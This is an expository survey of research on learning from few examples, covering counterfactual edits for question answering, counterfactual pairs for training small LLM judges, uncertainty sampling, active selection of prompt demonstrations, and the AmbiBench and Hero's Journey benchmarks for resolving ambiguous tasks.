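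### Pairs for questions with free-form answers

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so it is clear what a changed label means, but the answer to a reading question can be any phrase. *COFFEQA* extends few-shot distillation to such questions by keeping the question and editing the passage so that the answer changes. If a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and the question asks when it opened, GPT-4o-mini proposes a similar answer, such as 1934, and edits the passage to support it. The method handles only answers that are people, places, organisations, dates or numbers.

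Such an edit separates two rules that a model might follow. The model could take the answer from the passage or recall it from pretraining. Both rules give 1932 for the original passage, but only the first gives 1934 for the edited one.

The teacher may itself rely on memory, so the researchers check each edit with a score called Context Following Difficulty:

score = loss ratio ÷ (agreement + δ).

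Agreement measures the word overlap between the teacher's answer to the edited passage and the intended new answer. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if no words match. A model's loss on an answer is higher when it assigns that answer a lower probability. The loss ratio is the teacher's loss on the new answer given the edited passage, divided by its loss given only the question. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Only edits with a score of 0.3 or less go into the training set.

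If the teacher answers 1934 and its loss falls from 4.0 without the passage to 0.4 with it, the score is about 0.1 and the edit passes. If the teacher still answers 1932, agreement is zero and the score is very large. If the teacher correctly answers 1934 but its loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, the score is about 0.8 and the edit fails, because the passage made that answer only slightly more likely.

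The teachers needed this check far more on some datasets than on others. The Qwen2.5 teacher, with 7 billion parameters, answered 83.9% of the original SQuAD questions exactly right and 79.4% of the edited ones. On TriviaQA its score fell from 73.5% to 31.5%, probably because it had memorized the real answers to many trivia questions. Without a check, its probabilities would often teach the student to ignore the edited passage. In experiments with T5, an older family of models from Google, the check generally increased the gain from the edits, most clearly with 32, 64 and 128 training examples. On TriviaQA, the best limits were maximum scores of 0.2 and 0.3, and a stricter limit of 0.1 removed nearly all the gain.

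The main experiments again compare training sets of equal size, containing either only originals or half originals and half edits. The T5 teacher had 770 million parameters and its student had 220 million, while the Qwen2.5 student had 1.5 billion. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers under standard distillation, averaged over five datasets.

| Training examples | T5, originals only | T5, half edited | Qwen2.5, originals only | Qwen2.5, half edited |
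|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| 32 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| 64 | 54.8 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 61.8 |
| 128 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 58.5 | 60.9 |
| 256 | 55.6 | 59.5 | 59.1 | 60.6 |

The half-edited sets did better in every row, but the T5 student trained on originals did worse with 256 examples than with 16. This seems to be due to how the researchers chose the originals. They ranked the questions by how close the teacher came to giving a different answer and used the closest ones, on the theory that these need the smallest edits. In a separate experiment, they divided the ordinary questions into three groups by this measure and trained students on 100 from each group. Students trained on the closest group got 56.9% right, compared with about 67% for those trained on either of the other groups.

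That 67% is higher than any average in the table, and higher than 64.8%, the best average that edits achieved with the paper's other two distillation methods. Edits therefore made up for some of the harm from a bad choice of questions, but choosing easier questions and editing nothing might have worked better. The researchers did not test edits of the easier questions, which would be the most useful comparison for applying the method.

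### Training a model to grade answers

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's output, for example to decide whether an answer contains invented facts. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) train small models for this job in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They start from the problem that graded answers to different questions differ in many ways at once, so rival rules can fit the same grades.

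For each graded answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another answer to the same question that should get the opposite grade. DeepSeek-R1 then decides which of the two answers meets the criterion. It does this twice, once with the answers in each order, because models that compare two texts can favor whichever comes first. The pair goes into the training set only if both decisions agree with the original grade. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

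The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately for each of six criteria. Each model learned both to grade single answers and to choose between the two answers in a pair, but was tested only on single answers. The scores below are macro-F₁ in percent, which gives equal weight to passing and failing answers. The last column, calculated from the training set sizes, shows how many graded answers ended up with an accepted partner.

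| Criterion | Before training | Single answers | Pairs | Both | Accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds AI-written | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 74.2 | 445 of 450 |
| Criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 91.3 | 583 of 616 |
| Harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 89.6 | 642 of 700 |
| Invented facts | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 373 of 396 |
| Correct tool settings | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 89.9 | 610 of 696 |
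| Correct answer | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 97.7 | 489 of 578 |
| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 90.4 | 3,142 of 3,436 |

Pairs alone raised the average by only 1.4 points. A model can learn to pick the better of two answers without learning how good an answer must be to pass. The audit has a related weakness because DeepSeek-R1 compares the two answers instead of grading each one. It might approve a pair in which both answers fail but one is less bad.

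Adding pairs to single answers raised the average by 2.5 points, but it also nearly doubled the amount of training. For the first criterion, the student had 900 training examples without pairs and 1,790 with them, and it went through the data four times in either case. The proportions were similar for the other criteria. The researchers did not try adding the same number of new graded answers instead of pairs, a test Huang and colleagues had applied to edited sentence pairs. The researchers also trained each model only once, so the one-point gain on harmful content could easily be chance.

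Some of the new answers are also more than small edits. In the paper's example, the question is how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives advice about how close to stand, and the new one refuses and offers to talk about personal safety. The two differ in length, tone and subject as well as in harmfulness. A student trained on such pairs could learn to pass only refusals, and would then fail a harmless answer that isn't a refusal.

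An overlap between training and test questions may have raised the score for correct answers. That score is based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. The researchers assigned each question's two answers to training or testing separately, so the true answer could be in the training set and the false one in the test set. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then write a false answer to the same question for training, which might well contain the same misconception as the test answer.

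The researchers also gave the written criteria to several leading models without training them on the task. The best, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6, well below the small model's 90.4. Training on ordinary graded answers had already brought the small model to 87.9, so contrasts account for little of the gap. Some of the gap may come from conventions that the instructions don't fully convey. For example, the labels for "sounds AI-written" are the majority vote of five language models.

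### Gains away from the edited feature

Hamman and colleagues suggest that edits may help a student rely less on spurious features. Their tests can't show this, because each student was tested on the dataset that supplied its training examples, where a spurious feature would still be predictive.

*COFFEQA* also trained students on questions from Google searches and tested them on three other question sets. The scores are percentages of overlap with the right answer, so partly correct answers get some credit. The edits raised the average from 53.4 to 54.5 for T5 and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Qwen2.5. With only 16 training examples, the edits lowered the Qwen2.5 student's score on all three sets.

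Qwen2.5 gained more on passages in which the researchers had replaced the answer with another of the same type. Its average rose from 49.2 to 53.6 on these passages and from 66.2 to 67.7 on the original ones. The training edits had made the same kind of replacement, so the larger gain shows that the student learned from them. T5 gained about the same on both kinds of passage, but that result needs checking. For 128 training examples, the paper's tables list identical scores on original and altered passages for how often the T5 student agreed with its teacher, which suggests a copying error.

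In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a clearer difference between tests on edits and tests on other text. They had GPT-4o-mini edit sentences, then trained RoBERTa-large on the originals and edits with an added contrastive objective. Accuracy at detecting sexist statements rose from 49.2% to 88.5% on human-edited tests, close to the 91.8% achieved with human edits. On a separate, unedited dataset, it rose only from 81.0% to 83.4%.

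Their results for sentiment look better, but most of the improvement didn't require contrasts. After training on film reviews, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 85.4% on tweets and from 79.4% to 92.7% on SST-2. The researchers also tried a cruder method, which replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps words without trying to change the label. It reached 81.2% on tweets and 89.7% on SST-2, about two thirds of the first gain and three quarters of the second. Over all six sentiment tests, it averaged slightly more than human edits (91.5% against 90.7%). Human edits were still 1.8 points better on the edited reviews, where contrasts should matter most.

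## Letting the model choose the examples it is least sure of

The writer of a contrast example must choose which feature to change. If nobody at the company suspects that its mail filter relies on account type, they won't think to write a calm message from a paying customer. Uncertainty sampling doesn't require that suspicion, because it uses the filter's probabilities to choose which messages an employee labels.

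### How the selection works

Suppose the company has 40 labelled messages and 10,000 unlabelled ones. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on the 40, runs the resulting filter on the unlabelled messages, and asks an employee to label the five with the least certain predictions. It then fine-tunes the original pretrained model on all 45 labelled messages and repeats the cycle until it has spent its labelling budget.

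The least-confidence score introduced earlier, a(x) = −max p(y | x), is one way to rank the messages. Another is the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. A third is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is largest when the probabilities are spread evenly. The table applies all three to a filter with three labels.

| Message | Escalate | Reply | Archive | Least-confidence score | Margin | Entropy |
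|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm outage report, paying customer | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| "Hello?" | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.45 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Angry complaint, paying customer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Least confidence ranks "Hello?" first because its most probable label has a probability of 0.45, and entropy also ranks it first. The calm outage report has the smallest margin because its top two labels are nearly tied. When there are only two possible labels, these measures all produce the same order.

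Separating examples tend to rank high because rival rules pull the filter's answer in different directions. To see this in a simple two-label filter, let t be 1 for an angry message and −1 for a calm one, and let c be 1 for a paying customer and −1 for a free user. The filter computes

s = vt + wc, probability of "escalate" = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ),

where v and w are the weights it has learned. In the forty training messages t and c are always equal, so training makes v + w large but doesn't determine how the total divides between them. If both weights are 2, an angry message from a paying customer has s = 4 and a probability of 0.98. A calm message from a paying customer has s = 0 and a probability of 0.5, so it goes to the employee first.

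The weights don't have to be equal for this to work. If v is 1 and w is 3, the filter escalates the calm message with a probability of 0.88. That is high, but the procedure only ranks messages against one another, and 0.88 is still lower than the 0.98 the filter gives to messages on which the rules agree. The same reasoning applies to any pair of features the filter has picked up, even if no one has named them. A message that splits the remaining rules evenly is also the best choice for the halving method described earlier.

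### Birds on the wrong background

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, the edited bird photographs mentioned earlier. The task is to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of land birds appear on land and 95% of water birds on water. In the test photographs, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a model that classifies by background alone gets half of them wrong.

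The researchers started with 40 labelled photographs and an image network pretrained on a large general collection. They added 320 more labels, five at a time. A random choice of 320 would include only about 16 birds on the wrong background. With the same number of labels, the network trained using uncertainty sampling scored 11 points higher on average than the one trained using random selection, and 25 points higher on the mismatched photographs. Half the test photographs are mismatched, so a 25-point gain on those would raise the average by roughly 12 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs must therefore have stayed about the same or fallen slightly.

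The gains were smaller on the other datasets. The last column shows roughly what share of random selection's labels uncertainty sampling needed to match random selection's final accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Gain with equal labels | Labels needed to match random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land bird or water bird | 11 points | 20% |
| iWildCam | species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 points | 56% |
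| Treeperson | whether a photograph contains a person | 2 points | 63% |
| Amazon | star rating of a product review | 1 point | 77% |

Treeperson is the dataset most similar to Waterbirds, but its photographs are unedited. In training, about 90% of the photographs with people also contain a building, and about 90% of those without people contain a tree. The other two datasets are difficult because the iWildCam test photographs come from cameras in new locations and the Amazon test reviews come from new reviewers. The gain on Amazon was 2.5 points at the tenth percentile of reviewers, ranked by how well the model did on their reviews.

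In a smaller experiment on Waterbirds, the researchers began with 32 labelled photographs and added 64 more, one at a time. They repeated this with twelve different starting sets. Average accuracy was 69.9% with random selection and 85.6% with uncertainty sampling. They also made versions of Waterbirds in which 50% to 95% of the birds appeared on their usual background. The advantage of uncertainty sampling grew as that share rose, as one would expect if the benefit comes from finding scarce separating examples.

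The selected photographs also support this explanation. The method chose mismatched birds of both kinds far more often than chance would, so it wasn't just picking water birds, which make up only 23% of the training data. In Treeperson, it favored photographs of people without buildings and buildings without people. It also selected more Amazon reviews from rare product categories, although the model never received the categories as input.

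### The part played by pretraining

Uncertainty sampling helped only when the model was pretrained. When Tamkin and colleagues started from networks with random weights, it did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse, even after they tried a range of training settings. On Waterbirds, the untrained network selected too many photographs with water in the background, whichever bird was in them, so it found the land birds on water but missed the water birds on land.

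More pretraining data also seemed to help. On iWildCam, two networks pretrained on a larger image collection beat random selection, while one pretrained on a smaller collection did not. The deeper of those two networks did no better than the shallower one.

The researchers think this happens because pretraining makes the relevant features easier to separate with a flat boundary, and uncertainty sampling has strong theoretical guarantees for classifiers with such boundaries. In their experiment with linear classifiers, described earlier, the classifier identified the right combination of bird and background 40.2% of the time with the pretrained network and 31.1% with the untrained one. Guessing would give 25%. The gap was largest for water birds on land (63% against 19%), the group the untrained network failed to seek out.

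This fits the explanation, but 40% is not a high score, and the experiment shows only that better features and better selection occur together. The simple filter above suggests why they might be connected. It can rank the calm paying message as uncertain only if it measures both tone and account type, and a network without pretraining may not have learned to measure both after forty examples.

### Confident mistakes and hard cases

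If v is 0 and w is 4, the filter gives a calm message from a paying customer the same probability as an angry one, 0.98. The procedure therefore gives the calm message low priority, and the filter can go on making the same confident mistake. Tamkin and colleagues mention separate research on finding such errors among the high-confidence answers that uncertainty sampling skips.

The opposite problem is that the filter may stay unsure about a message whatever the company does. A filter that has learned the tone rule perfectly could still give "Great, another outage" a probability near 0.5. An employee who labels fifty such messages will use up the budget without learning whether account type matters. Mislabelled examples make this worse, because people often disagree about the messages that a filter is unsure of. Tamkin and colleagues list label noise and hard-to-learn examples among the reasons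 earlier attempts at this kind of selection often disappointed, and they say their method needs fairly reliable labels.

Pretraining may not make uncertainty sampling effective when the task's images look very different from the pretraining data. In preliminary tests on tissue images of tumors and on satellite photographs, uncertainty sampling with a network pretrained on everyday photographs did no better than random selection or did worse. The researchers suggest that tasks like these may need specialised models.

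The model can also select only from messages the company already has. If every paying customer who wrote in last year was angry, the ten thousand unlabelled messages contain no calm message from a paying customer, so somebody has to write one.

### Choosing demonstrations for a prompt

A company that puts examples in a prompt can use the same idea to decide which ones to label. Because the model isn't retrained between rounds, the company would normally select examples only once.

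*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways to choose 16 demonstrations. It tested 15 models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 15 classification and 9 multiple-choice tasks. The first method chose examples at random. The second, diversity, sorted the examples into 16 clusters by meaning and took one from each. The third, similarity, took the 16 examples closest in meaning to the test question, so each question had its own prompt. The fourth, uncertainty, took the examples whose text the model rated least probable.

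Choosing demonstrations by similarity worked best overall, followed by diversity, random choice, and then uncertainty. The selection method could matter more than the size of the model. On classification tasks, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters scored higher on average with similar demonstrations than a model with 20 billion parameters did with random ones. The top method depends on the measure, however, since in one comparison similarity had the highest F₁ but diversity had the highest accuracy.

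These results are weak evidence against using uncertainty to find separating examples, because the method measures how improbable a message's text is, not how unsure the model is of its label. A message full of product codes and spelling mistakes is improbable even if its label is obvious, while a calm, well-written message from a paying customer is quite probable. Margatina and colleagues used this measure because their models had no trained classification layer to give label probabilities. They also found that the largest GPT model they tried (20 billion parameters) began to do better with uncertain demonstrations than with certain ones, so the ranking may not hold for today's much larger models.

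Choosing examples by similarity doesn't separate two rules when the features they rely on always go together in the labelled examples. For a calm message from a paying customer, the closest examples would be calm messages from free users and angry ones from paying customers, which fit both the tone rule and the account rule. This method also requires labels for every example that a future question might retrieve, so it doesn't reduce the labelling work.

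#### Questions with inconsistent answers

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, measured uncertainty by asking a model the same question repeatedly. Their method, Active-Prompt, is for prompts in which each demonstration includes the reasoning that leads to the answer. The model answers each of up to 1,000 questions ten times. One measure of uncertainty is

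disagreement = number of different answers ÷ number of answers.

If five attempts at an arithmetic problem give 18, 18, 20, 18 and 24, there are three distinct answers, so the disagreement is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. This measure works badly for yes-or-no questions, since a nine-to-one split gets the same score as a five-to-five split. Entropy distinguishes between them (0.33 and 0.69), so the researchers tested it as well. A person then writes out the reasoning and answers for the four to eight most uncertain questions, to use as demonstrations.

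The table gives average accuracy in percent over eight sets of arithmetic, commonsense and letter-manipulation questions, for two OpenAI models.

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set, one answer per question | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Standard set, most common of many answers | 67.9 | 79.1 |
| Randomly chosen questions | 71.8 | 79.4 |
| Questions with most disagreement | 74.9 | 80.9 |
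| Questions with highest entropy | 75.3 | 81.6 |

Randomly chosen questions are the fair baseline, because the same person wrote their demonstrations in the same way. Selecting the questions the model was least sure of added between 1.5 and 3.5 points over that baseline. Gains over the standard set are larger, but they include the effect of new demonstrations, which seem to have added 3.9 points for text-davinci-002 even when the questions were random.

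Diao and colleagues also tried asking the model to rate its own confidence, from "very confident" to "wrong answer". This worked badly, and they suspect that the model was overconfident. Repeated sampling avoids self-ratings, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets the lowest possible disagreement score.

Questions that one model was uncertain about also made good demonstrations for others. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 scored 74.2% with standard demonstrations, 77.1% with questions it selected itself and 78.7% with questions selected by Meta's Llama 2. This suggests that the method mostly finds questions that are difficult for any model. A worked solution to a difficult problem can be useful, but the task here was not ambiguous, since the correct answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on which rule the author had in mind.

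#### Examples from either side of a close decision

A method by Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, comes closer to choosing separating examples. For each test item, the model first scores all the possible labels without seeing any demonstrations, and the two most probable labels form the ambiguous pair. The method then searches a labelled training set for similar texts and applies up to three filters:

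- The correct label must belong to the ambiguous pair.
- The model must have labelled the text wrongly.
- The model's wrong label must also belong to the ambiguous pair.

The model was unsure between love and joy for the test item "Ok! I like making friends". It answered joy when given four demonstrations that were merely similar to the item, but gave the correct answer, love, when given four that had passed the filters. The demonstrations that pass all the filters are texts about love that the model had labelled joy, or texts about joy that it had labelled love, so they separate the model's current rule from the intended one.

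Gao and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM 2 on three datasets: film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, sexist statements in four categories, and Reddit comments with 28 labels. Compared with choosing demonstrations by similarity alone, adding the first filter raised the average F₁ score by 1.5 points, the first two by 2.2, and all three by 2.6. With all three filters, the smaller model gained 3.9 points and the larger one 1.4. Without the filters, the smaller model averaged about 45.5 with similar demonstrations, which was lower than its average of about 46.8 with no demonstrations.

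The researchers give a simpler explanation for part of the gain. The ambiguous pair usually includes the right answer, and models tend to repeat labels that appear in the prompt. On the Reddit comments, demonstrations with only two labels therefore steer the model away from the other 26, whatever the texts contain. The second and third filters don't change which labels can appear, so the 1.1 points they add are a better estimate of what the choice of texts contributes. The method also needs thousands of labelled examples to search through, which the company with forty messages doesn't have.

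### Labelling variants that a program writes

An employee who can't find a calm message from a paying customer in the archive could label one written by a program. Mocha, the labelling tool based on Variation Theory, works this way. It also avoids the problem of confident mistakes by looking for sentences on which two models disagree, however confident each is.

In Mocha, the user trains a model that classifies text by simple patterns, such as "contains *good* or a synonym". Suppose the user labels "Breakfast was delicious", a sentence from a restaurant review, as "products", and the model learns that pattern for the label. GPT-4o then generates phrases that match the pattern but concern another subject, such as "good but overpriced", and rewrites the sentence around one of them. The pattern still labels the new sentence "products", a language model suggests "price", and the user chooses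 the label.

#### A simulation without human labellers

In *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (2024), Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues first tested the generated sentences in a simulation. They took the original texts and their labels from existing datasets of Yelp reviews, requests to a virtual assistant, and tweets that express emotions. Using between 10 and 170 labelled originals, they compared their method with random selection, clustering, uncertainty sampling and other alternatives. The classifiers were BERT and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o received the examples in its prompt.

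The generated sentences helped most with fewer than 70 labels, when the new method performed up to twice as well as the alternatives. The benefit shrank as labels were added. The researchers measured BERT's uncertainty from its output scores. For GPT-4o, they used its written statements of confidence, a kind of measure that had already failed for Diao and colleagues, so the GPT-4o results are weak evidence about measures based on probabilities. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the new method adds generated sentences to the labelled originals and so supplies more examples.

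The quality checks also show that clean contrasts are hard to write. According to GPT-4o, 98% of the generated Yelp sentences fitted the intended new label, but only 45% no longer fitted the old one. For example, "Breakfast was good but overpriced" is about both the food and the price, so it doesn't clearly separate the two labels. The method filters out such sentences before training.

#### Eighteen people and three versions of the tool

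In the later study of Mocha by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 18 people did the labelling. Half worked on Yelp reviews and half on sentences from tales that express emotions. Each person used three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each, in varying order, and labelled both original sentences and generated variants.

| Version | Variants based on the model's patterns | Changed words highlighted | Average number of labels |
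|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 70.8 |
| 2 | yes | no | 69.7 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 84.6 |

People took about the same time to label the first variant of a sentence in all three versions. They finished the rest of the batch significantly faster in version 3 than in versions 1 and 2, which did not differ from each other. The time saved therefore came from the highlighting, which lets people skip the words they have already read. Ratings of mental effort did not differ between versions.

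The researchers argue that both parts of the design contributed, because the highlighting depends on variants that keep most of the original sentence. Their experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test highlighting on variants written without the patterns. Ordinary minimal edits with highlighting might have been just as quick to label.

The researchers trained the model on each person's labelled originals, with and without the labelled variants, and compared its answers with that person's labels. Adding the variants raised the F₁ score for 16 of the 18 people and lowered it for one, from 0.92 to 0.78. The average F₁ score rose from 0.52 to 0.72. Average precision, the share of the model's positive answers that were correct, rose from 0.63 to 0.87, and average recall, the share of positive cases it found, rose from 0.47 to 0.64. As in the simulation, the variants gave the model more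 training examples, and the researchers did not compare them with the same number of additional ordinary sentences.

One participant's session shows more directly how a variant can expose an unintended rule. The model had learned to label a sentence "fearful" if it contained "sister" or a synonym, because the few fearful sentences so far happened to mention a sister. The participant saw this pattern on the screen and labelled variants that mentioned a sister but expressed a different emotion. The model then replaced "sister" with patterns based on "frighten", "stand" and "small", only the first of which is obviously related to fear.

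## AmbiBench: finding which of two features counts

A separating example helps only if the learner notices what it rules out. AmbiBench, a benchmark that Tamkin and colleagues introduced in their December 2022 paper on task ambiguity, tests this with sentences in which either of two features could determine the label. A program generates the sentences, so researchers can calculate how many examples a perfect learner would need.

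### Six tasks in three pairs

Every sentence follows one of three templates, and each template has two features that vary.

| Typical sentence | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| The hiker is in the cave | human or animal | indoor or outdoor location |
| She is in the museum with the rabbi | "he" or "she" | religious or secular leader |
| Noam Chomsky was not in the theatre | proper or common noun | negated or not |

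Each of the six features has its own task, in which that feature determines the label and its partner is spurious. The program randomly assigns the labels, X and Y, to the feature's values, so the letters themselves provide no clue to the answer.

A prompt gives an instruction such as "Output 'X' if the sentence contains a [category withheld] and 'Y' otherwise", then a series of labelled sentences. The table shows the first four sentences of one prompt. The last two columns show the labels each rival rule predicts if the first label is correct under both.

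| Sentence | Label | Subject rule | Location rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photographer is in the restaurant | Y | Y | Y |
| The mountain lion is in the river | X | X | X |
| The hiker is in the cave | X | Y | X |
| The butterfly is in the grocery store | Y | X | Y |

The first two sentences fit both rules. The hiker rules out the subject rule, so the label must depend on location.

### What a perfect learner could do

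Before the first label, four rules are possible, since X could stand for humans, animals, indoor places or outdoor places. The first label leaves one rule about the subject and one about the location. Compared with the first sentence, each later one is equally likely to change neither feature, both features, only the subject or only the location. The two rules disagree in the last two cases, so each new example has a 1/2 chance of settling the task. Therefore

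chance that the task is still ambiguous after m examples = 1 ÷ 2ᵐ⁻¹.

After the first example, a learner needs two more on average, just as it takes two coin tosses on average to get heads, so the average total is three. A minimal pair always identifies the rule with two examples, the fewest any method can guarantee with four possible rules. If "The hiker is in the cave" and "The hiker is in the museum" have different labels, location counts, and if they have the same label, the subject does.

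The third sentence in the prompt shows which feature counts only when compared with an earlier sentence, because the label X for a hiker in a cave fits both "human" and "outdoor". *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) makes the same point about prompts in which all but one of the examples are ambiguous. In one of its tasks, the rule either adds a certain number of tokens to the input or multiplies the number already there.

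Tamkin and colleagues compare people and models with an "oracle" that guesses until the examples make the task clear and then answers perfectly. This standard is lenient because a learner that can't yet choose between two rules can still answer correctly when both give the same answer, which happens half the time. If it guesses on the rest, it gets 75% right on average.

| Labelled examples seen | Chance the task is still ambiguous | Oracle's accuracy on the next sentence | Best possible accuracy |
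|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Over twenty sentences, the best possible learner would make one mistake on average and the oracle one and a half.

### Two examples and an instruction

In the first experiment, each prompt had two labelled sentences that differed in both features, such as a horse in the woodlands and a student in a laboratory. The sentence to classify mixed the features, such as a mountain lion in a film studio. The labels fit either feature, so only the instruction could show which one counted. One version of the instruction named that feature, and the other gave only "[category withheld]". The researchers gave each model 720 prompts of each version and recruited 84 people, who answered one prompt each.

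Without the category, neither people nor models can average more than 50% across a pair of tasks. People and many of the models scored about that. Several base models, trained only to predict text, did worse because they often answered with another letter, such as Z. Putting the made-up word "wug" in place of the category made no difference.

People got every answer right when negation was the feature that counted, although nothing in the prompt indicated that it was. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people. If so, the same bias should make them fail when the proper noun counts, because the two rules always give different answers on the final sentence. The perfect score is also based on fewer than ten answers.

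With the category named, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, came close. All the other models did fairly badly, including two base models with more than 170 billion parameters. Both successful models were large and had further training on human feedback, such as people's ratings of answers. Smaller models with similar training did badly, so Tamkin and colleagues conclude that success required both size and feedback. But OpenAI had not published the sizes of its feedback-trained models, and those models may also have differed from the base models in other parts of their training.

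### Up to twenty examples

The second experiment withheld the category and relied on examples alone. The researchers gave each model 720 prompts of twenty sentences and measured its prediction for each sentence given the labelled ones before it. They also tested 96 people, sixteen for each feature, who saw the correct label after every answer.

The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people. The people did about as well as two base models, AI21's J1-Jumbo and OpenAI's curie, which beat the rest of OpenAI's models. Curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, consistently outperformed davinci, which has 175 billion. Human feedback training lowered curie's accuracy but greatly raised davinci's. T0++ and Flan-T5, two models trained on large collections of written instructions, did worse than the people.

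Every model fell well short of the oracle, even though the oracle is not the best possible learner. Even the smallest models reliably answered X or Y by the end of the prompt, so trouble with the format does not explain the gap. The human participants may have become tired or distracted over twenty sentences, and Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best model's score superhuman.

A model could also sort the sentences well without being able to name the rule. After the twentieth example, the researchers asked the two best models what the withheld category was. The models sometimes gave the right answer, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but did poorly on the other four categories.

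The paper's most practical test involves commands that create cloud storage for a company's users. Both demonstrations used Japanese names and placed the storage in Japan. When text-davinci-002 wrote commands for people with other kinds of names, it sometimes placed the storage outside Japan, and did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one demonstration that paired a name of the same origin as the test names with storage in Japan made the model nearly perfect on other names of that origin. The test did not cover whether a demonstration with an American name would also correct the mistakes on Greek ones.

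### Tuning on prompts that begin ambiguous

The difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 suggested that a model could learn to use separating examples. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that some of the feedback data contained vague instructions followed by a few examples that clarified them. OpenAI had not released that data, so the team tried to produce the same effect in davinci.

They fine-tuned davinci on four of the six tasks and tested it on the remaining pair, then repeated this with each of the other pairs held out. In one round, the tuning prompts covered subjects, locations, pronouns and leaders, and the test prompts covered proper nouns and negation. Each round used 272 tuning prompts, 68 per task, and 240 test prompts. Each tuning prompt contained 4 to 20 labelled sentences, so the 272 prompts contained roughly 3,300 in total.

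A second copy of davinci received control prompts in which only one feature varied. If location determined the label, for instance, every subject might be an animal, so a boar could be replaced by a worm but not by a firefighter. The control prompts used the same templates, words and letters as the other model's prompts, but never required the model to work out which of two varying features determined the label.

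Tuning on the ambiguous prompts closed the gap with text-davinci-002 on all three held-out pairs. The tuned model appeared to do better than text-davinci-002 over the first eight examples. The control model did not improve, so familiarity with the format cannot explain the gain.

The tuned model can't have learned that negation or proper nouns matter, because neither feature varied in its training when that pair was held out. The feature that counted also changed from one tuning prompt to another, so a fixed preference would not have helped. Comparing the sentences on which the two features disagreed helped in every prompt. By the formula above, more than 95% of the tuning prompts should contain enough information to settle the task, although the researchers call them ambiguous. The model therefore practised resolving ambiguity. The control prompts gave no such practice, because a model could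 succeed on them by noticing whatever varied.

Joshi and He's edited pairs taught a model which features matter in a single task. Davinci instead learned a way of using examples, and it still needed new examples in the prompt to identify which feature counted. It may have learned only that "one of the two things that vary determines the letter", since all six tasks have that structure. A support message has many features, and the right rule may combine several. The experiment also used only one base model.

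These models all date from 2022 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are poor evidence of what models can do now.

### A newer test that controls what the examples can settle

A model may fail to find a rule because it reasons badly or because the examples fit more than one rule. Hero's Journey, a benchmark by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), uses a text adventure to tell these causes apart. The player must defeat a guardian who has a class, such as ranger, and a role, such as prophet. A hidden rule determines either which weapon the player needs or which extra steps to take, and the prompt contains accounts of earlier players who succeeded.

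In one task, class determines the weapon's size and role determines its color. Suppose the accounts cover only a ranger-prophet, who needed a large red weapon, and a captain-chirurgeon, who needed a short purple one. These guardians differ in both class and role, so either could determine the size. The benchmark therefore requires a chain of accounts in which each guardian shares a class or role with the next, so that each adjacent pair is a minimal pair.

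The same condition applies when class and role each add to the weapon's size. Suppose a ranger-prophet needs size 4, while a ranger-berserker and a merchant-prophet each need size 3. Changing ranger to merchant subtracts 1, and so does changing prophet to berserker, so a merchant-berserker needs

3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

This works only if the player assumes that the two effects add together, because the three accounts alone are consistent with a merchant-berserker of any size.

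There are eight tasks, four about weapons and four about steps. The main score multiplies the success rate by a measure of efficiency. If trying every option would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, then

efficiency = (n ÷ t − 1) ÷ (n − 1).

Success on the first of five possible attempts scores 1, and success on the third scores 0.17. The paper's worked example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which does not follow from the formula. A separate score, also from 0 to 1, measures how well the player can state the rule. The table averages both scores over each group of four tasks.

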